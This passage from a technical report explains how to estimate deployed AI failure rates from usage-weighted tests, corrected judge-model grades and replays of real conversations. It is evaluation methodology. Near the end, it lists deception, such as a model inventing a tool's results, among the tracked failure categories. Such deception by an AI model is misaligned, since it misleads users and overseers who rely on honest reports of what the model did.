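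The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sorts whole Claude conversations by their main output. Explanations make up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. These shares cover the chat product and Cowork, which handles longer office tasks, but not the coding agent Claude Code.

In the Claude data, the mix also changes from day to day. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. In the five-task example, if health advice rose from 10% to 15% of tasks at weekends, the usage-weighted rate would rise from 1.31% to 1.46%.

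Researchers outside the companies can also use public chat logs such as WildChat, a large collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. These logs contain the full text, so an evaluator can see what people ask within a category, which the companies' published shares don't show. However, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) cautions that public data sets lean towards casual use. This makes them better for learning what health questions look like than for estimating how common those questions are.

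### Matching tests to usage categories

The first step is to sort test prompts and real use into the same categories. OpenAI published the full instructions it gave its classifier, so an evaluator can use them to classify the test prompts. The published topics may still be too broad. OpenAI's documentation for the first release puts health in practical guidance, along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas, so that category's 28.1% share can't be used as the weight for health advice. For tasks at work, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) has a finer breakdown, with 165 activities.

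Small categories are sensitive to classification errors. Suppose 1% of tasks concern health, and the classifier labels all of them correctly but also labels 1% of other tasks as health. The measured health share will be about 2%, which doubles the weight of every health failure.

Next, the units have to agree. If a source gives the share of messages mᵢ in each category, and a task in that category takes tᵢ messages on average, the share of tasks is

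(mᵢ/tᵢ) / Σ(mⱼ/tⱼ)

Suppose agentic work makes up 5% of messages. If an agentic task takes one message and other tasks take five, every 100 messages contain 5 agentic tasks and 19 others, so agentic work is 21% of tasks. Differences this large in messages per task occur in practice. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt.

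The usage shares should also be specific to the model being tested. Anthropic's largest models, Opus, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. An evaluator who weighted Opus's results by the company-wide usage mix would probably give coding too little weight.

### A different mix, and use that nobody tested

Suppose the agentic share in the five-task example doubles from 5% to 10%, adding half a million agentic tasks a day, and the other four shares shrink in proportion. With the tested rates, the total failure rate falls from 1.31% to 1.24%. This apparent improvement occurs only because the model passed all 20 agentic tests, which makes the tested agentic failure rate 0%. The next table keeps the credibility estimates for the other four cells and varies the agentic rate.

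| Agentic failure rate | Total with 5% agentic use | Total with 10% agentic use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as tested) | 1.14% | 1.08% |
| 1.28% (pooled with the other cells) | 1.21% | 1.21% |
| 4.4% (pooled towards an expected 5%) | 1.37% | 1.53% |
| 13.9% (upper limit from 20 passes) | 1.84% | 2.48% |

Pooling gives agentic tasks nearly the same failure rate as the rest, so the change barely affects the total. This stability comes from assuming that the cells are exchangeable. For an evaluator who expects agentic tasks to fail more often, the change raises the total by 16,000 failures a day.

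A category with no tests is a more extreme case. Much of a system's usage can be spread across many less common tasks. The ten most common tasks made up only 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A test suite covering only those ten would leave 81% of the traffic untested.

Suppose 5% of use in the example falls outside all five task types, so that the original shares add up to 95%. The tested task types then contribute 1.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and each percentage point of the failure rate in the untested 5% adds 5,000 failures a day.

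| Failure rate in the untested 5% | Deployment-wide rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15% | 115,000 |
| 1.44% (the group mean) | 1.22% | 122,000 |
| 5% | 1.40% | 140,000 |
| 20% | 2.15% | 215,000 |
| 100% | 6.15% | 615,000 |

Dropping the untested use and rescaling the other shares to 100% assumes that the untested use fails at the average rate of the tested use. The group mean is a slightly better default because the hierarchical model also gives a range for a new cell, 0.22% to 3.8%. Both defaults treat the untested uses as a random selection, but evaluators often leave a use out because it is new or hard to grade, which may also make it more likely to fail. The first and last rows require no assumptions. An evaluator who can't defend a narrower range should report that the tests cover 95% of use and give the rate for that part separately.

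Doubling the agentic share as well changes very little if the group mean applies. The total is again 1.22%.

### Uncertain shares

An evaluator may have only a small sample of real use to estimate the shares from. The usual model is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. Its parameters again act like counts of earlier observations. If the prior gives category *k* a count of aₖ, and A is the sum of these counts, then after observing mₖ tasks of that kind among M logged tasks the expected share is

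(mₖ + aₖ)/(M + A)

For fixed failure rates, uncertainty about the shares gives the total a variance of

(Σ wᵢpᵢ² − R²)/(M + A + 1)

where the wᵢ are the expected shares. The numerator is the usage-weighted variance of the failure rates between cells. If all cells failed equally often, errors in the shares would not matter.

Suppose the shares in the five-task example came from a random sample of 200 logged tasks. With the tested failure rates and little prior weight, uncertainty in the shares contributes a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. Combined with the 0.34 points from the tests, this gives 0.35. With a log of only 20 tasks, the shares would contribute 0.24 points. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen tasks is therefore enough to estimate the mix in this example, and running more health tests would reduce the error more than enlarging the log. The formula covers only random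 error, so it doesn't account for the error from using a log of another product or of last year's users.

The choice of prior counts can matter when the log is small. The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which Walley introduced in 1996, fixes only their total, *s*, and allows every possible division among the categories. The expected share is lowest when category *k* gets none of the prior weight and highest when it gets all of it:

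mₖ/(s + M) and (mₖ + s)/(s + M)

If s = 2, a common choice, and 10 of the 200 tasks in a log are agentic, the bounds are 10/202 and 12/202, or 5.0% and 5.9%. A category that never appeared in the log has bounds of 0% and 1.0%. The width is s/(s + M) for every category, so it shrinks as the log grows.

These bounds apply to an expected value and leave out sampling error. The Wilson interval for 10 in 200 runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, much wider than 5.0% to 5.9%. The shares also can't all be at their upper bounds at once, or all at their lower bounds, because they must add up to 1. To bound the overall failure rate, the evaluator assigns the whole prior weight first to the cell with the lowest failure rate and then to the one with the highest, which gives 1.30% and 1.34% here. If the prior weight could also go to an unseen category that always fails, the upper bound would be 2.29%.

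### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine usage weights with partial pooling and sets of priors in a method they call HIP-LLM, for "hierarchical imprecise probability". They divide use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Each domain gets its own beta-binomial model, in which the success rates of the subdomains come from

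Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

where μ is the domain's average success rate and ν, which measures how closely its subdomains resemble each other, plays the role of the credibility constant K. The evaluator gives μ a Beta(a, b) prior and ν a gamma prior with mean c/d.

The usage weights apply at two levels. A domain's success rate is the average of its subdomains' rates, weighted by their shares of the domain's use. The overall rate is the average of the domain rates, weighted by the domains' shares of all use. Multiplying the two weights gives the subdomain's share of all use. Keeping them separate lets an evaluator change the assumed share of coding without changing how coding is divided between Python and data science. Either set of weights can be fixed numbers or probability distributions.

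To avoid relying on one prior, the evaluator gives a range for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, calculates the posterior for many combinations, and reports the lowest and highest results. The paper suggests a way to set these ranges from an expert's opinion. If an expert expects a success rate of 80% to 90%, with a confidence worth 30 to 100 observations, *a* may range from 8 to 18, *b* from 2 to 4 and *c* from 3 to 10, with *d* fixed at 0.1. But *a* = 8 with *b* = 4 gives an average of 67%, well below the expert's estimate, so an evaluator who uses independent ranges should check the extreme combinations.

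HIP-LLM's main output is the probability that the model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure. For a known failure rate R, this is (1 − R)ⁿ. At a rate of 1.31%, the model has a 27% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. When the rate is uncertain, the evaluator has to average (1 − R)ⁿ over the posterior, because inserting the average rate underestimates the probability. The earlier agentic posterior has a 70% chance of a 1% failure rate and a 30% chance of a 5% rate, so the probability of no failures in 100 tasks is 26%. Inserting the average rate of 2.2% would give 11%.

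The formula also assumes that each task in the run is drawn independently from the whole usage mix, but real users specialise. If every user in the five-task example stuck to one type of task, and the tested rates were right, 41% of users would complete 100 tasks without a failure, even though the deployment-wide rate would be unchanged.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no usage data, so they set the weights by benchmark size, which made reading 85% of the assumed use. Their results still show why the weights matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, but only 55.2% on RACE-H. Increasing RACE-H's share of reading tasks from 10% to 90% would raise GPT-4o's failure rate on reading from 13% to 41%. Sonnet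 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so its failure rate would rise only from 11% to 15%.

A simulation with known true rates compared different weights. The table shows the absolute error in the overall success rate for the simplest method, which estimates each subdomain separately with a uniform prior.

| Weights | 1,900 tests | 19,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the number of tests | 1.27 points | 0.47 points |
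| True weights with 20% noise | 1.20 points | 0.27 points |
| True weights | 0.78 points | 0.68 points |

Using the true weights improved the estimates with the smaller sample but gave the worst ones with the larger sample, so these results are poor evidence for how much good weights improve accuracy. HIP-LLM's estimates with the smaller sample were ranges, with errors that could be smaller or larger than the simple method's. With the larger sample, two of its ranges for the median lie entirely below the 90% intervals printed beside them, which is impossible if both are correct. The paper also gives GPT-4o the lowest RACE-H score of the four models in one place and ranks it second in another. The method's general approach is sound, but these experiments don't show that it predicts better than simpler methods.

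HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, and it treats tasks as independent if each starts in a fresh session. An evaluator who thinks two domains are related can group them under a new, larger domain, where they share a prior. To test the effect of dropping fresh sessions, the researchers asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and then raised the assumed success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. The overall estimate moved smoothly, but this tests a change in the average rate, not what happens when one failure makes the next more likely. That dependence matters most for the probability of a run with no failures.

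### Three models and a vote

Many products now combine several models, and the combination may fail at a different rate from any of its members. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to such systems. Its example system reads saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models read each page separately, and the system keeps every statement that at least two of them report.

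If Φ is the probability that at least two of the three models fail, and *v* is the probability that the voting step itself fails, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v)Φ

This can never be lower than *v*, however many models vote. The formula slightly overestimates failures for full sets of three answers, because when two models omit different statements, the other two models can still outvote each omission.

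The researchers tested each model ten times on each of nine substances. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons, leaving 267. The researchers divided the substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and assumed that the first category made up 20% of real use and the second 80%. They chose these shares instead of estimating them from a log, so the results did not depend on the method's imprecise Dirichlet bounds.

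| System | Failed runs | Failure rate, counting runs | Failure rate, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest posterior average over the set of priors, so it leaves out sampling error. When every run counts as an independent test, voting looks much better than the weakest model and no better than the best one. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in about 4% of runs.

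However, ten runs on one substance are far from independent, and all seven Gemini failures came from a single substance. Counting each substance once widens the ranges so much that they nearly all overlap, and nine substances are too few to tell whether voting beats GPT-5-mini. The last figure in the table counts a substance as failed only if most of its runs failed. If one failed run is enough, the range for the vote becomes 11.6% to 40.1%.

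The vote failed only once, in a case the formula doesn't cover. A Gemini call had failed, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. The voting step is also worth testing separately, because if it failed 5% of the time, the predicted range would be 8.3% to 10.8%, which is no clear improvement on Gemini alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the usage mix by letting the share of single-statement substances range from 5% to 35%. This widened the predicted range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the width still came from uncertainty about the models, just as the tests contributed more error than the shares in the five-task example.

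### Harder inputs in the same category

The main weakness of usage weighting is that real inputs in a category may be harder than the tests. Suppose that coding tasks in the five-task example are either easy, with a 0.5% failure rate, or hard, with an 8% rate. If 20% of the tests are hard, the model fails 2% of all coding tests, as observed. But if 40% of real coding tasks are hard, the failure rate in use is 3.5%. Even with exactly the right coding share, the estimated total would be too low, because coding would produce 52,500 failures a day instead of 30,000.

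One remedy is to split the category by difficulty and weight the parts separately, but this works only if the evaluator can recognise a hard task in the usage log before knowing the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues define their two categories by how many hazard statements the official record lists, which the evaluator wouldn't know in advance. They suggest using something visible in the input instead, such as the size of the molecule. For coding, an evaluator might use the length of the request, the programming language or the number of files.

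Splitting also leaves fewer tests in each cell. Five task types, three levels of difficulty and two languages make 30 cells, with an average of 69 tests each in the example. Survey statisticians handle this with multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates the small cells with a hierarchical model and then weights the estimates by population shares. This method can correct only for features recorded for both the tests and real use.

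Some differences in use are hard to record, such as how much the system decides for itself. Anthropic rated this for Claude on a scale from 1 to 5 and found that Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. A writing test based on chat would therefore miss part of what happens when someone asks an agent for a finished article and doesn't review the drafts.

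Users also change what they ask as models improve. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* links the growth of particular uses to new capabilities. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, media requests rose to 7.8% of messages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), and had reached 8.8% by September. An evaluator who weighted a model's tests by the mix of requests before its release would have given too little weight to tests of its new capabilities.

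A shift towards harder tasks can cancel an improvement. Suppose a new model halves both coding failure rates, to 0.25% and 4%, so the failure rate on the old tests falls from 2% to 1%. If users respond by bringing it more hard tasks, until these make up 60% of their coding work, the failure rate in use will be 2.5%. That is lower than the 5% the old model would have had on the same work, but higher than the 2% it had on the old tests.

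The published data show that the mix of topics changes, but not whether tasks within a topic are getting harder. Evaluators can partly account for changes in the mix by calculating the overall failure rate for several plausible mixes before release and updating each topic's share afterward. They can also take test prompts from recent real conversations, which reflect the current difficulty of tasks and let researchers measure how much changes in usage distort a forecast.

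## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

So far, we have counted failures as if the grader were always right. Evaluators with large test sets usually use another language model as the grader, because having people read every output is too slow and expensive. These graders miss some real failures and flag some acceptable outputs (false alarms). A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Papers on language-model graders often swap the two terms because they treat a correct answer as the thing to detect. In this report, the thing to detect is always a failure.

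### Why false alarms matter most when failures are rare

Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of outputs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. On average, 100,000 outputs give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable outputs | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| All outputs | 659 | 99,341 | 100,000 |

The apparent failure rate is 0.66%, more than three times the true rate, and 76% of the flags are false alarms. Grading more outputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

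If p is the true failure rate, the apparent rate is

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With this grader, missed failures and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 2.4%. The grader overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. A cell with a true rate of 0.4% would appear to fail 0.82% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would appear to fail 3.7% of the time, so a tenfold difference would look less than fivefold.

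### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving that equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is 0.00159/0.795, which recovers the true rate of 0.2%. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate.

The answer is exact only because the example assumes that the evaluator knows the grader's accuracy. In practice, people have to label a *calibration set* of outputs that the grader has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

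[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs that only the grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failed outputs in the calibration set. When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so errors in the specificity matter far more than errors in the sensitivity. The next table assumes 100,000 graded outputs and 50 labelled failures.

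| Acceptable outputs labelled | Expected false alarms among them | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.63 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.28 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.10 points |
| Specificity known exactly | – | 0.04 points |

Even with 1,000 acceptable outputs labelled, the standard error is larger than the 0.2% rate. The corrected rate is 0.45% if people happen to find three false alarms among them instead of five, and −0.05% if they find seven. There is about a 24% chance that they find seven or more, which makes the corrected rate negative.

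A negative corrected rate means the grader flagged fewer outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate would produce. Some researchers set such results to zero, which is reasonable for a single published figure as long as nobody reads it as proof that the model never fails. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to detect similar pairs of review comments, did this whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%. That threshold came from 3 false alarms in 94 labelled pairs, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 9.0%. To account for this uncertainty, the study drew new values of the sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

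The correction fails when J is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0/0. The language-model grader had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate did not use the grader's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator should therefore measure the accuracy of the final verdict, because the failure count is based on it.

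### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the apparent rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error in that sample:

p = a − (grader's failure rate in the sample − human failure rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find two failures, while the grader flagged seven. The grader's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.66% − 0.5% = 0.16%.

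A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

p = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (a − grader's failure rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is larger for more accurate graders. For 1,000 random human labels and 100,000 graded outputs, the example gives these approximate standard errors:

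| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.29 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.23 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.14 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.24) | 0.13 points |

Two of the methods give worse estimates than human labels alone. The grader disagrees with people on 0.54% of outputs, while only 0.2% of outputs are failures, so its average error is harder to estimate than the failure rate. Rogan–Gladen would match human labels alone here only if the grader's specificity were about 99.9%.

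*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. It also shows that, for pass/fail results, no standard estimator using the same data has lower variance than PPI++.

One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration set can have a different failure rate from the outputs under test. As Lee and colleagues point out, only the grader's sensitivity and specificity need to stay the same. If half the outputs in the calibration set are failures, the grader's failure rate for that set will be 9.75 points too low, because it misses a fifth of the failures. Plain prediction-powered inference would then estimate a failure rate of 10.4% instead of 0.2%.

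### Tests on language-model graders

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that caught 70% of wrong answers and passed 90% of correct ones, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals based on the raw grades almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

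They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, to estimate the win rates of six models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. None of the seven graders they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

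Chen and colleagues compared the methods on newer Arena data, in which Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and repeated the split 1,000 times. For some combinations of grader and models, the raw grades' 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the original method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. These graders seem to have added no precision, though, because the normal formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

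Both studies support correcting raw grades, but most of their win rates are far from zero, and the lowest rate Chen and colleagues simulate is 10%. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about failures as rare as 0.2%, for which the methods' accuracy depends mainly on the grader's specificity.

### Labelling suspicious outputs more often

A grader can be more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. In *stratified labelling*, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of all outputs. If people label 124 of the 659 flagged outputs in the example and 876 of the 99,341 that passed, the standard error falls to 0.07 percentage points, half what it would be with 1,000 outputs chosen at random. This split gives the lowest variance for 1,000 labels, with 12% of them going to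 flagged outputs, which make up only 0.7% of all outputs.

The estimate is weakest on the 40 failures that the grader missed. If people label 876 passed outputs, they have a 70% chance of finding none of these failures. The estimate would then leave them out, even though the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at 0.34% of passed outputs. A grader that gives a risk score instead of a verdict can reduce this problem, because people can read a larger share of the passed outputs with higher scores.

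The evaluator can reweight outputs only if they were selected at random with known probabilities. Methods that pick the most informative cases can leave a bias that is hard to notice. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, tested one such method on a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, the method's estimates were consistently too high, but the usual error measure hardly changed because variance fell as the bias grew.

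### How Pinterest measures policy violations

Large platforms have to estimate how often users see content that breaks their rules, which is also a rare event in a huge volume of traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to violating content, so an item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as an item with one.

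The system first selects items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected items, and the system estimates the rate as

Σ (Cᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/πᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the number of views, Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of selecting the item. Dividing by πᵢ cancels the oversampling, since an item with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. An AI evaluator could use the same formula with C = 1 for every output.

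Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Relying more heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-score items got enormous weights. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but introduced almost no bias, so an evaluator can still use a poor risk score for sampling if a less precise estimate is acceptable.

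Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, however, so Pinterest also has people check them. Before launching a metric, it compares the language model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and afterwards it sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers. It normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies Rogan–Gladen once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Checking that condition can require a large sample. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.01%, and by the rule of three, showing that the grader is below it takes about 30,000 acceptable items without a false alarm.

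Pinterest also keeps a "golden set" of items labelled by experts. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, used it to compare graders of adult content with a single non-expert reviewer. GPT-5's false-alarm rate was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's with a prompt designed to avoid false alarms, and 16.5 points higher with a more balanced prompt. An evaluator who changes the grader's prompt therefore has to recalibrate it. Repeated tests on the same version of the golden set can reveal technical faults in the grader, and tests on newly added items can show whether it handles new kinds of content.

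The golden set is designed to include many rare and borderline items, so its false-alarm rates shouldn't be used to correct estimates for ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues estimate those rates from the daily sample instead.

All these corrections assume human labels are correct, but people also make mistakes. The majority vote of three reviewers caught 4.0 points more violations than a single reviewer, with a false-alarm rate 2.8 points lower. Reviewers should also label outputs without seeing the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed reviewers that verdict. People tend to agree with a verdict they can see, which makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

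Pinterest uses calibrated scores to avoid labelling a new sample for every experiment. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) divides items into ten groups by score, estimates each group's violation rate once, and weights those rates by each group's share of views in an experiment. This is poststratification with scores as the categories. In one experiment, which filtered out high-scoring items, the method estimated a fall of 1.03 points, while labelling new samples with a language model gave 0.70. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. The method assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to be violations in every experiment, which is a lot for an evaluator to assume about two different AI models.

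### Calibrating by task and by model

Suppose a grader flagged the failures in the five-task example and nobody has checked them. The next table corrects the failure rates, assuming the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on every task. The last column raises the false-alarm rate on health advice to 2%, as might happen if the grader flags sound medical answers.

| Task type | Flagged | Corrected, 0.5% false alarms throughout | Corrected, 2% false alarms on health |
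|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.40% | −0.13% | −0.13% |
| Information lookup | 1.50% | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| Coding | 2.00% | 1.89% | 1.89% |
| Health advice | 4.00% | 4.40% | 2.56% |
| Agentic tool tasks | 0.00% | −0.63% | −0.63% |
| Usage-weighted total | 1.31% | 1.02% | 0.84% |

Changing the grader's accuracy on one task, which makes up a tenth of use, moves the total by about 18,000 failures a day. The evaluator should keep the negative values until after adding up the cells, because setting them to zero first would raise the total from 1.02% to 1.10%.

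Differences in grader accuracy between cells also distort pooling. If the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across cells, it would add about 0.000025 to the between-cell variance of the flag rates, more than a third of the 0.0000687 estimated for the example. The credibility formula would count this variation as real differences between tasks and so give each cell's own record too much weight. More tests would not help, because the grader would make the same errors on them. The evaluator should correct each cell before pooling and include the uncertainty of the correction in the within-cell variance.

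The same grader can also be much better at judging one model than another. In the Arena tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's J was 0.43 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how such differences affect comparisons. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with one calibration set for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error because it divides any calibration mismatch by J. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9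 points, and its interval did not include the true 4.8-point lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. But a small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

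Calibrating the grader separately for each condition avoids this bias but makes small differences harder to detect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions this way. It used Jeffreys priors for the target rate, sensitivity and specificity, so that a calibration set with no missed cases did not imply perfect sensitivity. The resulting interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

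An evaluator who can't label a large calibration set for every task should label more outputs from the most heavily used tasks. In the five-task example, an error of 0.1 points in the false-alarm rate on writing changes the estimated total by about 5,000 failures a day, compared with about 600 for the same error on agentic tasks.

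## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

A developer that already runs a popular model can avoid much of this weighting and matching by testing its next model on a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this method *Deployment Simulation*, and Williams and colleagues published a test of it in June 2026. They compared their forecasts with the failure rates measured after release, a comparison few evaluators have the data to make.

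### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
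4. Freeze the grading instructions for every tracked kind, including any that the audit found, and grade the replies. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real traffic and compare.

A uniform sample of turns follows the operational profile, so evaluators don't have to define task types or estimate usage shares. If the tested rates in the five-task example were right, replaying 100,000 tasks would estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. The sample also includes easy and hard requests in their real proportions, which weighting by category can't guarantee.

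However, the sample reflects how people used the old model, which also wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix. The replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

### The test on four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers forecast failure rates for the three later models using traffic from each one's predecessor. They made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcomes and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

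The study covered 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The sample excluded business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary text chat.

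Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first reused each of the previous model's failure rates unchanged. The second was based on scores on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts chosen because they had caused failures before. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. To convert the scores into forecast rates, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category relating the logarithm of the production rate to the logarithm of the score, using data from only three earlier models.

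### How close the forecasts came

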